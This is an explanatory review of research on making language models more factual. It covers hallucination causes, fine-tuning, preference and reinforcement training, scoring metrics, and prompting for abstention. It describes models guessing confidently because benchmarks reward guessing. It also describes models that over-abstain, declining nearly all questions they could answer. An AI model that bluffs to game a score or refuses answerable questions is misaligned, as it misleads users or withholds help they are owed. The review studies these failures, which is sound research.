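# Reducing hallucination in language models: prompting, training, and how far the gains carry over

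## What does it mean to make a language model more factual, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, its developers fit it to an enormous body of writing so that it assigns a probability to every possible next word. They then teach it to follow instructions and answer questions, a stage called post-training. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models write fluently whether or not the content is true, and researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all in the wrong season.

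A more factual model gets more of its statements right and declines to answer where it would otherwise be wrong. Declining, for instance by saying "I don't know", is called abstention. Training a model to do both is called factuality alignment. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, whereas prompting changes only the text the model receives. Few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples to that text, and chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Retrieval uses a search tool to find relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt.

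Whether a model can avoid hallucination entirely also depends on how abstention is treated. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) cites a theorem that any computable model must hallucinate on some inputs. The theorem allows exactly one correct output per input, so "I don't know" counts as an error. A model that always abstains states no falsehoods but is useless, so the practical problem is to cut false statements without losing too many true ones.

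### Missing facts, failed recall and misread sources

Surveys usually sort hallucinations by what the text contradicts. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call an error intrinsic if it contradicts a source document and extrinsic if it adds something the source does not contain, even if the addition is true. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for text that contradicts the training data or the world. These labels describe the output, but the choice of remedy depends more on the cause. The model may lack the fact, have the fact but still produce an error, or misread a source it was given.

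Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason why a freshly pretrained model makes up facts it lacks instead of abstaining. Any model that generates text can also be used as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability, and false otherwise. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate, provided that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier can only get them right if the training text supplied them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. The proof covers only pretraining. Post-training can move the model's probabilities away from those frequencies and make it abstain more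 often.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated missing facts from failed recall in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew six answers to each question, treated the model as having the fact if all six were right and lacking it if none were, and dropped the other questions. They then repeated the questions the model had answered correctly all six times, using altered prompts ranging from a plain request for "entirely factual and precise" answers to a prompt that opened with three false answers. The models got 4% to 24% of these questions wrong, and 4% to 12% wrong even with the plain request for factual answers.

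Simhi and colleagues next took 500 errors of each kind and began each prompt with an instruction to be factual despite any flaws in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the recall failures, depending on the model and the altered prompt, and between 0.8% and 3.2% of the errors from missing facts. Part of this large difference comes from how the recall failures were selected. The models normally answered these questions correctly but had failed under one particular prompt, so almost any change of prompt would have corrected some of them. The researchers report that other wordings worked just as well.

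In larger models, failed recall appears to be more common than missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it, two of which were reversed ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" became "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning. With reasoning, models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. The storage test was easier to pass, requiring one success in two tasks rather than four in four, which widens the gap between storage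 and recall. Wikipedia is also the text that pretraining is most likely to cover, so the share of missing facts must be higher for facts from obscure places.

If a fact is missing from the model, more pretraining or retrieval can supply it. Without those, prompting or post-training can at best get the model to abstain. If the model has the fact but fails to recall it, prompting, written reasoning and, according to Calderon and colleagues, post-training can help. Retrieving more information does not fix a misread source, because the information is already in the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

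Retrieval also reduces false statements less than one might expect. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Retrieval raised correct answers from 40.1% to 48.8%, but wrong answers fell only from 44.5% to 43.5%. The rest of the gain came from fewer abstentions, which fell from about 15% to 8%. Across four question sets, retrieval slightly raised the same model's wrong answers, from 53.1% to 54.1%, but cut those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 61.4% to 46.5%. The benefit seems to depend on how well the model uses the retrieved documents.

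### Three ways to change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example questions with target answers, adjusting its weights to make each target more probable. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target given the question. The model therefore learns whatever habits the targets share. If every target is a substantive answer, nothing in the loss favours "I don't know", and targets the model doesn't know can teach it to make up answers. One variant, R-Tuning, replaces the target with a refusal wherever the model lacks the answer.

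Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. Its most common form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_w - \log r_l)\big), \qquad r_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\,\vert\,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\,\vert\,x)}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\,\vert\,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\,\vert\,x)}$$

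Here x is the question, y_w the better answer and y_l the worse one. For factuality, the pair might be a true and a false answer or, on a question beyond the model's knowledge, a refusal and a false answer. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each fraction is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. At the start both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the model then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to about 0.63. A larger β makes the loss level off after smaller shifts, which keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. For a given β, the loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, so it can fall while the better answer becomes less probable, as long as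 the probability of the worse one falls by a larger factor.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward scores each one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) commonly takes the score from a separate reward model and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one question and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the others less probable. The choice of reward therefore strongly affects what the model learns. With this reward, an abstention would score 0 and get the same −0.58 as a false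 answer.

### Estimating the knowledge boundary

Several of these methods, and several metrics, depend on estimating which questions a model can answer. The line between the questions it can and can't answer is called its knowledge boundary, and researchers estimate it by sampling. Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) did this for *UALIGN*, a method that feeds estimates of the model's uncertainty into PPO training. They drew K = 10 answers per question, each with a different worked example in the prompt, and counted a question as known if at least one answer was right.

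That label depends heavily on K. If each sample has an independent chance p of being right, the question counts as known with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A question that the model gets right 2% of the time has an 18% chance of being labeled known with ten samples and a 99% chance with 256, the number that Wei and colleagues drew. Lucky guesses count too, and a model that picks at random among four plausible answers has a 94% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries. Simhi and colleagues required six right answers out of six, which would label very few such questions known.

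A larger K moves difficult questions from the unknown group to the known one, which lowers the same model's score on "known" questions. Simhi and colleagues found that different models make errors on different questions, so each model needs its own labels. "Unknown" means only that the model did not recall the fact under one set of prompts. By Calderon and colleagues' measure, many of these facts would count as stored in the model.

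### Scoring short answers

In an example with 100 questions, sampling classifies 60 as known and 40 as unknown. The model answers 45 of the known questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, and refuses 3. It refuses 10 of the unknown questions and answers the other 30 incorrectly. The table compares its scores with those of two extremes: a model that replaces all 13 refusals with wrong answers, and one that refuses every question.

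| Metric | Calculation | This model | Never refuses | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on known questions | 45 / 60 | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Truthfulness rate | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 45 / 100 | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | (12 + 30) / 100 | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| Net truthfulness score | 45 − 42 | 3 | −10 | 0 |

Xue and colleagues use two measures, precision on known questions and the truthfulness rate. The name "precision" can mislead, since statisticians normally use it to mean the share of all answers given that are right, here 45 of 87, or 52%. Their version ignores the unknown questions, so the model that never refuses still scores 75% while stating 13 more falsehoods. The truthfulness rate adds credit for refusing unknown questions, so it is subject to all the uncertainty about which questions those are.

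Accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net truthfulness score don't need such labels. Wei and colleagues call the net score "truthfulness"; the longer name distinguishes it from Xue and colleagues' rate. A negative net score means that the model would have scored higher by not answering at all. Negative scores are not rare. With plain prompting and no retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged −20.9 over Wei and colleagues' four question sets.

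### Scoring long answers

A long answer, such as a biography or an explanation, usually mixes true and false claims. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits the answer into single facts and checks each against a reference source, which was Wikipedia in the original paper. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, averaged over answers. If Wikipedia supports 16 of a biography's 20 claims, the biography scores 80%.

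FActScore measures the share of claims that a reference source supports, which is far more lenient than requiring the whole text to be free of error, the standard that Kalai and colleagues adopt in their theory. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, a 20-claim biography should score 95% on FActScore, but only 36% of such biographies would contain no falsehoods. A true claim counts as unsupported if the reference source omits it. FActScore also gives no credit for coverage, so five safe, supported claims score 100%. Because the average also leaves out refusals, a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining to write about obscure people. A FActScore therefore means little without the number of facts per answer and the share of prompts the model refused.

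### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero exactly when

p > L / (1 + L).

When the penalty L for a wrong answer is 1, as in the net truthfulness score, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) The model in the worked example earns 45 points at L = 0, 3 points at L = 1 and −81 at L = 3. It scores higher than it would by never answering only if L is below about 1.07.

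With L = 0 the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. This is the core of Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rank an honest refusal below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. They argue that guessing survives post-training because developers choose models and methods by these scores. Search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

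*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was −56.2, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When the models were told that only correct answers counted and were asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

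Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do. They tested this on four leading models of the time, along with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its net score from 43 to 52. When the rule was stated, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty. At zero penalty, it did so by picking the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still answering far too often for those penalties.

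The incentive follows from arithmetic and is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of present-day hallucination it causes, since the experiment did not include a model trained under different grading for comparison. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a penalty, so questions with no stated rule are closer to everyday use.

### How far from home a test is

A method that helps on the questions it was built for may not help on others. Test questions are in-domain if they come from the same source or task as the training data, and out-of-domain otherwise. "Training data" here means the fine-tuning data or the worked examples in a few-shot prompt, not the pretraining data, which may well have covered the subject already.

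A test can be out-of-domain to different degrees. The topic can change while the form stays the same, as when a model fine-tuned on film trivia is tested on medical trivia. The style of question can change, from polished quiz questions to the half-sentences people type into a search engine. The task can change from one-line answers to whole biographies, which also requires a different metric. The language can change too, and several of these changes often happen at once. Xue and colleagues trained on two general question sets and one on science, then tested on LSQA, a multilingual set of questions specific to particular languages. LSQA comes from a new source and covers new topics and languages, but the task is still to answer a short question, so success on it is little evidence that the model would write more factual biographies.

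The transfer ratio measures how much of a gain carries over to out-of-domain data. It is the out-of-domain gain divided by the in-domain gain, both measured against the same baseline. On Llama-3-8B, UALIGN improved precision over few-shot prompting by 5.10 points in-domain and 2.21 points on the out-of-domain dataset LSQA, a ratio of 0.43. The same model's truthfulness rate rose by 3.39 and 2.90 points, a ratio of 0.86, so changing only the metric doubles the apparent transfer.

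The ratio is misleading when the in-domain gain is negative. Plain SFT in the same experiment lost 4.16 points of precision in-domain and 9.26 outside, and dividing the second loss by the first gives 2.2, which looks like strong transfer even though precision fell in both settings. The ratio can also become very large when the in-domain change is close to zero. Chain-of-thought prompting lost 0.17 points in-domain and 3.39 outside, for a ratio of 20. Mixing metrics causes another problem. When one wrong answer in a hundred becomes right, accuracy rises by one point and the net truthfulness score by two, so a ratio that divides a gain on one by a gain on the other is off by a factor of two, regardless of how well the gain transfers. Dividing a FActScore gain by an accuracy gain has no clear meaning. The ratio is safe to interpret only alongside the two gains in points, and only when the in-domain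 gain is positive and clearly larger than the noise.

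## What can a prompt alone do?

The wording of a prompt can change which stored facts the model recalls and how readily it abstains, but if the model never learned a fact, the prompt has to supply it. That is why, in Simhi and colleagues' experiment, instructing the model to be factual corrected far more recall failures than errors from missing facts.

### Worked examples

A few-shot prompt might read "Capital of Peru: Lima. Capital of Kenya: Nairobi. Capital of Mongolia:". The model continues the pattern, so the examples set the form and length of the answer and steer the model towards recalling similar material. Examples can also mislead the model, as the three false answers at the start of one of Simhi and colleagues' prompts did.

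A prompt writer can encourage abstention by adding an example such as "Birthday of the first mayor of Nakuru: I don't know." This makes a refusal much more likely, but a handful of examples can't show the model which questions it can't answer. It might instead learn to refuse questions about birthdays, or every third question. The writer also has to find questions that this particular model can't answer, because an example that refuses a stored fact teaches the model to withhold answers it could give. Refusal examples should therefore change how often a model abstains more reliably than which questions it abstains on.

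### Reasoning before the answer

A chain-of-thought prompt might be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? Write down what you know about the club, then answer." Such prompts help with arithmetic, where each step depends on the one before. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that they also help with questions that have no steps, and traced the gain to two mechanisms. Writing more words before the answer gives the model more computation, whatever the words mean. Writing out related facts also makes the right answer easier to retrieve.

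Calderon and colleagues consider two further explanations. Reasoning may make answers vary more from sample to sample, so that at least one of several is more likely to be right, though this variety can't make a model consistently right. The model may also infer a fact that it doesn't store. If it recalls that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands, it can correctly guess that Oasis played their first gig there. Inference is the only way a prompt can draw out a fact that the model never learned directly, but it can also produce a plausible falsehood. Errors in the reasoning seem to matter, since *Thinking to Recall* improved accuracy by favouring reasoning without false statements.

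*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* compared prompt types on five older open models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B. The hallucination rate was 38.3% with vague prompts and 18.1% with chain-of-thought prompts. Part of that gain probably comes from asking a clear question, since a vague prompt is a weak baseline. In Xue and colleagues' tests, chain of thought gave slightly lower precision than few-shot prompting. The recall studies also concern models trained to reason, so an instruction to think step by step may do less for a model without that training.

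### Instructions to be careful

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) inserted one invented medical detail into otherwise standard clinical cases. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a single mitigation prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. A prompt of this type might read, "These notes may contain errors. Point out any term you can't confirm, and don't build on it."

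Such an instruction can work without adding any medical knowledge. The model only has to detect that the invented term matches nothing it has learned, and flag the term instead of continuing as if it were real. But the 7.67% covers only cases with a planted falsehood. A model that questioned every rare disease would score just as well, so a hospital would also need the rate of false alarms on accurate notes.

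The usual instruction for ordinary questions is "If you are not sure, reply 'I don't know'." In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. After every abstention they made the model give its best guess, to measure how many correct answers it had withheld. They compared this instruction with their own longer prompt, I-CALM, which includes a request for a confidence figure, a scoring rule (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining) and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Their rates imply the following results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions.

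| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45.3 | 51.7 | 3.0 | −6.4 | −109.8 |
| "I don't know" instruction | 22.6 | 6.4 | 71.0 | 16.2 | 3.4 |
| I-CALM | 36.4 | 20.0 | 43.6 | 16.4 | −23.6 |

The plain instruction removed most of the wrong answers, but the model kept only 47% of the correct answers it could have given, compared with 81% under I-CALM. The two prompts have almost the same net score because I-CALM's extra correct answers come with about as many extra wrong ones. The best level of caution therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the plain instruction is clearly better than I-CALM, and if there is no penalty, asking the question with no instruction is best.

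The same short instruction had very different effects on other models. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%, which makes it useless as an assistant. Asking for a confidence figure seems to help prevent models from answering so few questions. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from I-CALM, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%.

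### Stated thresholds

A more exact instruction sets a confidence threshold, for example "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure." This works only if the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, p, and compares it with the threshold. I-CALM's payoffs imply such a threshold, since answering is worth p − (1 − p), which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only when p is above 70%. But only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers under I-CALM were correct, so it was still answering too often.

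Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested prompts that state a threshold for answering on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The models responded to the explicit option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold.

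Allowing the models to abstain sharply reduced the number of correct answers. When forced to answer every question, they got about 47% of these questions right. With the "I abstain" line and a 50% threshold, they answered only about 7 of every 100 questions and got about 6 right. One model, OLMo 3 7B, declined 483 of 500 questions, although it answered about 155 of those correctly when forced to.

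Models can fail to apply a threshold rule even when they don't have to estimate their own confidence. In a separate test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and gave the threshold rule. The models' decisions still barely depended on the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models rarely abstained even under heavy penalties, and that telling them to base the decision on their confidence made a negligible difference. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded better, abstaining more as the stated threshold rose, though still too seldom.

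A simple alternative is to ask the model for a confidence score and use ordinary software to withhold answers that score below a cutoff. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, this gave a slightly lower error rate than I-CALM (32.3% against 35.5%) when both answered the same number of questions. I-CALM had fewer errors on the Gemini and Llama models.

### Self-checking by follow-up questions

Chain-of-verification makes the model check a draft piece by piece. Suppose the model writes that Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867. A second prompt reads "List questions that would test each claim in this draft." The model then answers each question, such as "Where was Marie Curie born?", without seeing the draft, because it might otherwise copy its own mistake. A last prompt reads "Rewrite the draft so that it agrees with these answers", and the model changes Kraków to Warsaw.

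The method relies on the model recalling a fact more easily when asked directly than in the middle of a long text, so it can correct errors caused by failed recall. But if the model never learned where someone was born, checking can't supply the answer. At best the check disagrees with the draft and the model drops the claim, and at worst it repeats the same falsehood.

A shorter version asks the model "Is this answer correct?" in a fresh conversation. Moon took the probability that the model gave to "yes" and withheld the answer when that probability was below a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the raw probabilities were so overconfident that the models would have scored higher by never answering. After Moon recalibrated the probabilities on questions with known answers, the models answered 46% of the questions at a 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers were right. The self-check contained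 useful information, but extracting it required labelled data, which goes beyond prompting alone.

### Majority voting

Voting means running the same prompt several times, for example "Think step by step, then give one name", and keeping the most common answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues combined voting with chain of thought, a method they called self-consistency, and improved results on several reasoning tasks.

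Taking the majority answer from several samples helps when the model usually recalls the fact, and hurts when it usually gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. The majority of five samples is then right 68% of the time, and this approaches 100% with more samples. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and this falls towards zero with more samples. In both cases, voting reduces the randomness of a single sample and makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be returned. Votes can also be used to decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, for example, withholds an answer if two attempts disagree.

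Shared errors limit the gain however many votes one collects. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes to which n correlated votes are equivalent:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

If the correlation between votes, γ, is 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones. Even votes from different models may not be independent enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that the majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Repeated samples from one model all come from the same weights, so they probably share even more of their errors.

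### Why the wording matters so much

Moon also tried several wordings on the same 12 models and 500 questions. All but one of the prompts in the table stated a 75% threshold.

| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Rule plus a request for a brief reply | 9% |
| Second paraphrase of the rule | 10% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| Rule stated as penalty points | 24% |
| First paraphrase of the rule | 35% |
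| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

A person would read most of these prompts as the same request, but a language model can respond to them differently. Its decision to abstain depends on the probabilities of the first few words of its reply, which the prompt shifts directly. A prompt makes refusal more likely if it mentions refusing or contains a phrase that resembles the refusals in the model's post-training. If the model is about as likely to answer as to abstain on many questions, a small shift changes its decision on all of them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the same sensitivity to wording in Gemma 3 27B, which was tested on 20 paraphrases of one threshold prompt. At a threshold of 100%, a compliant model should almost always abstain, but Gemma abstained more than 80% of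 the time with only 13 of the 20 paraphrases.

Companies often instruct models to be brief to save money and time. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, gave 17 models factual questions along with questions built on satire and misinformation. They compared neutral system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, with prompts such as "Answer the question briefly". The brevity prompts significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered performance by up to 20%. One question, based on a satirical story, asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. In a few words, a model can name a country but can hardly explain that the story is satire. Brevity probably does less harm when a question has a plain answer, and in a biography it reduces the number of claims that could be false.

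The user's wording also has an effect. In the same tests, 10 of the 17 models were significantly worse, by up to 15%, at rejecting a false claim when the user sounded confident of it.

One approach is to edit the user's prompt before the model reads it. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for small models that run on phones and similar devices. One helper corrects typing errors, another rephrases clumsy sentences, and a third adds at most three relevant facts. The system leaves well-written prompts alone and rejects edits that stray too far from the original. GPT-5 judged whether answers contained hallucinations. Averaged over three test sets, the share of answers without hallucinations rose from 44.5% to 48.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 51.9% to 53.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

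The gain on the larger model is small, at seven more acceptable answers in each set of 500. The editing helped more with damaged prompts. After the researchers deleted 15% of the words, POaaS raised the 3B model's accuracy on reasoning and commonsense tasks from 40.2% to 47.6%. POaaS is not a pure prompting method, because its helpers are fine-tuned models. The fact-adding helper was trained on Wikipedia text and can supply facts that the answering model lacks.

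### Can a prompt overfit?

A prompt changes no weights, but it can still overfit, which means fitting the questions used in development at the expense of others. This can happen because its writer chooses the examples and wording by looking at results on some set of questions. However, a prompt is too short to store many answers, and removing it ends any harm it does.

When a developer tests several prompts and keeps the one that scores best, chance alone can make that prompt look good. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 100 questions. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, and that 9-point gain will vanish on new questions. Larger development sets shrink this effect, but they don't help if the new questions are of a different kind.

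Moon ran a small test of that second problem. For each of the 12 models, Moon picked the prompt format that scored best on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the "I abstain" line scored best on TriviaQA for 11 models, and the choices also worked well on PopQA. At 50%, the plain rule scored best for 10 models, but the choices did badly on PopQA. They scored below a confidence cutoff calibrated on TriviaQA, which in turn scored slightly below the "I abstain" line, though that last gap was within the noise. The choices at 50% probably did badly because the models know fewer of the answers in PopQA, so a prompt that lets them answer freely lowers the score more there.

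Other prompts carry over better to new datasets. Zong and colleagues ran most of their detailed experiments on PopQA, then tried I-CALM with five models on PopQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the full prompt separated wrong answers from right ones better than versions that left out the principles or the reward for abstaining. The effect was strongest and most consistent on PopQA. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, so the result provides little evidence about biographies or conversations.

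Automatic prompt optimisation takes selection further by having a model write many candidate instructions and keeping those that score best. Shim and colleagues tested three such methods, using the same small Llama model to write the prompts and answer the questions. All three methods led to less factual answers than the original prompt, on both models and all three test sets. The 8B model's average factuality fell from 51.9% to between 48.1% and 50.9%. The prompts may have overfitted to the questions used in the search, but the methods also added roughly 2,800 to 4,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each prompt, which may have distracted a small model. Comparing scores on the questions used in the search with scores on new questions would separate the two explanations.

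## Why can fine-tuning make a model invent more, and can a prompt undo it?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a target answer more probable whether or not the model stores the fact behind it. Suppose a training example asks for the birthday of the first mayor of Nakuru and supplies a date. If the model already stores that date, training only strengthens an existing link. If it doesn't, training can lower the loss either by memorising this one date or by making plausible dates more probable whenever a question asks for a birthday. The second change is easier to learn because it lowers the loss on many examples at once. It also affects questions where the model should abstain, or where it could have recalled the right answer.

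Leo Gao suggested in 2021 that fine-tuning could make a model invent more, and John Schulman raised the same idea in 2023. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites them both. That paper and two others tested the idea in the spring of 2024.

### A default answer for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that fine-tuning teaches a model one default response for whatever it doesn't recognise. They call this an intelligent "blind guess". It is the distribution of answers, the same for every question, that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

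$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\, D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here D_unf is the set of unfamiliar examples, and s_i is the target answer or reward for question x_i. In SFT, the blind guess matches the frequencies of the targets. If half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples have the answer B and half have C, guessing B and C equally often gives an average loss of about 0.69, compared with about 1.39 for guessing evenly among all four letters.

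Kang and colleagues built that case with Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but its answers drifted towards an even split between B and C as questions became less familiar. They then trained three models on TriviaQA. They trained the first on the true answer to every question, and its answers became increasingly wrong as the test questions became less familiar. The second had "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. The third had just as many "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The 2025 version of the paper adds supporting experiments on Mistral 7B.

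Models trained with reinforcement learning also have this default, and the reward determines it. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

### What new facts do to old ones

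Gekhman and colleagues measured how much existing knowledge a model loses when it learns new facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from Wikidata, such as "Where is Benedict located?" They asked the model each question with ten different few-shot prompts and collected its top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, giving 170 answers per question. They labelled a question "unknown" if none of these answers was right (36% of questions) and "highly known" if all ten top answers were right (24%). They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

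The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate development questions peaked (the early stopping point), it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Deleting the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference at this stage, but they did damage when training continued. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. By then, it answered just 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

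A linear formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the examples are unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a training set fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. Learning unknown facts of one kind, such as where a place is located, can also cause errors on another kind, such as who founded a company. On seven kinds of question absent from training, the coefficient for unknown examples was −3.0 instead of −8.3, so the harm was roughly a third as large.

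Training on facts that the model recalled under some prompts but not others gave 43.6% accuracy at early stopping, compared with 40.5% for training only on highly known facts. Most of the gain came on test questions about facts of this same kind, which the model recalled only under some prompts.

Relabelling also helped. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the targets of the unknown half with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of test questions at early stopping and got 61.8% of those right. Its net truthfulness score was about 14, against −14 for the model trained on the original targets. The relabelled model gave about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Longer training barely changed its score.

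### Better training answers can make a worse model

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more accurate training answers produce a more accurate model by training Llama 2 7B to write biographies. The model generated one set of training biographies from a prompt with worked examples. It generated the other with retrieved documents in its prompt, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. The researchers then had each trained model write biographies of 183 people without retrieval.

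| Training | FActScore | Supported facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
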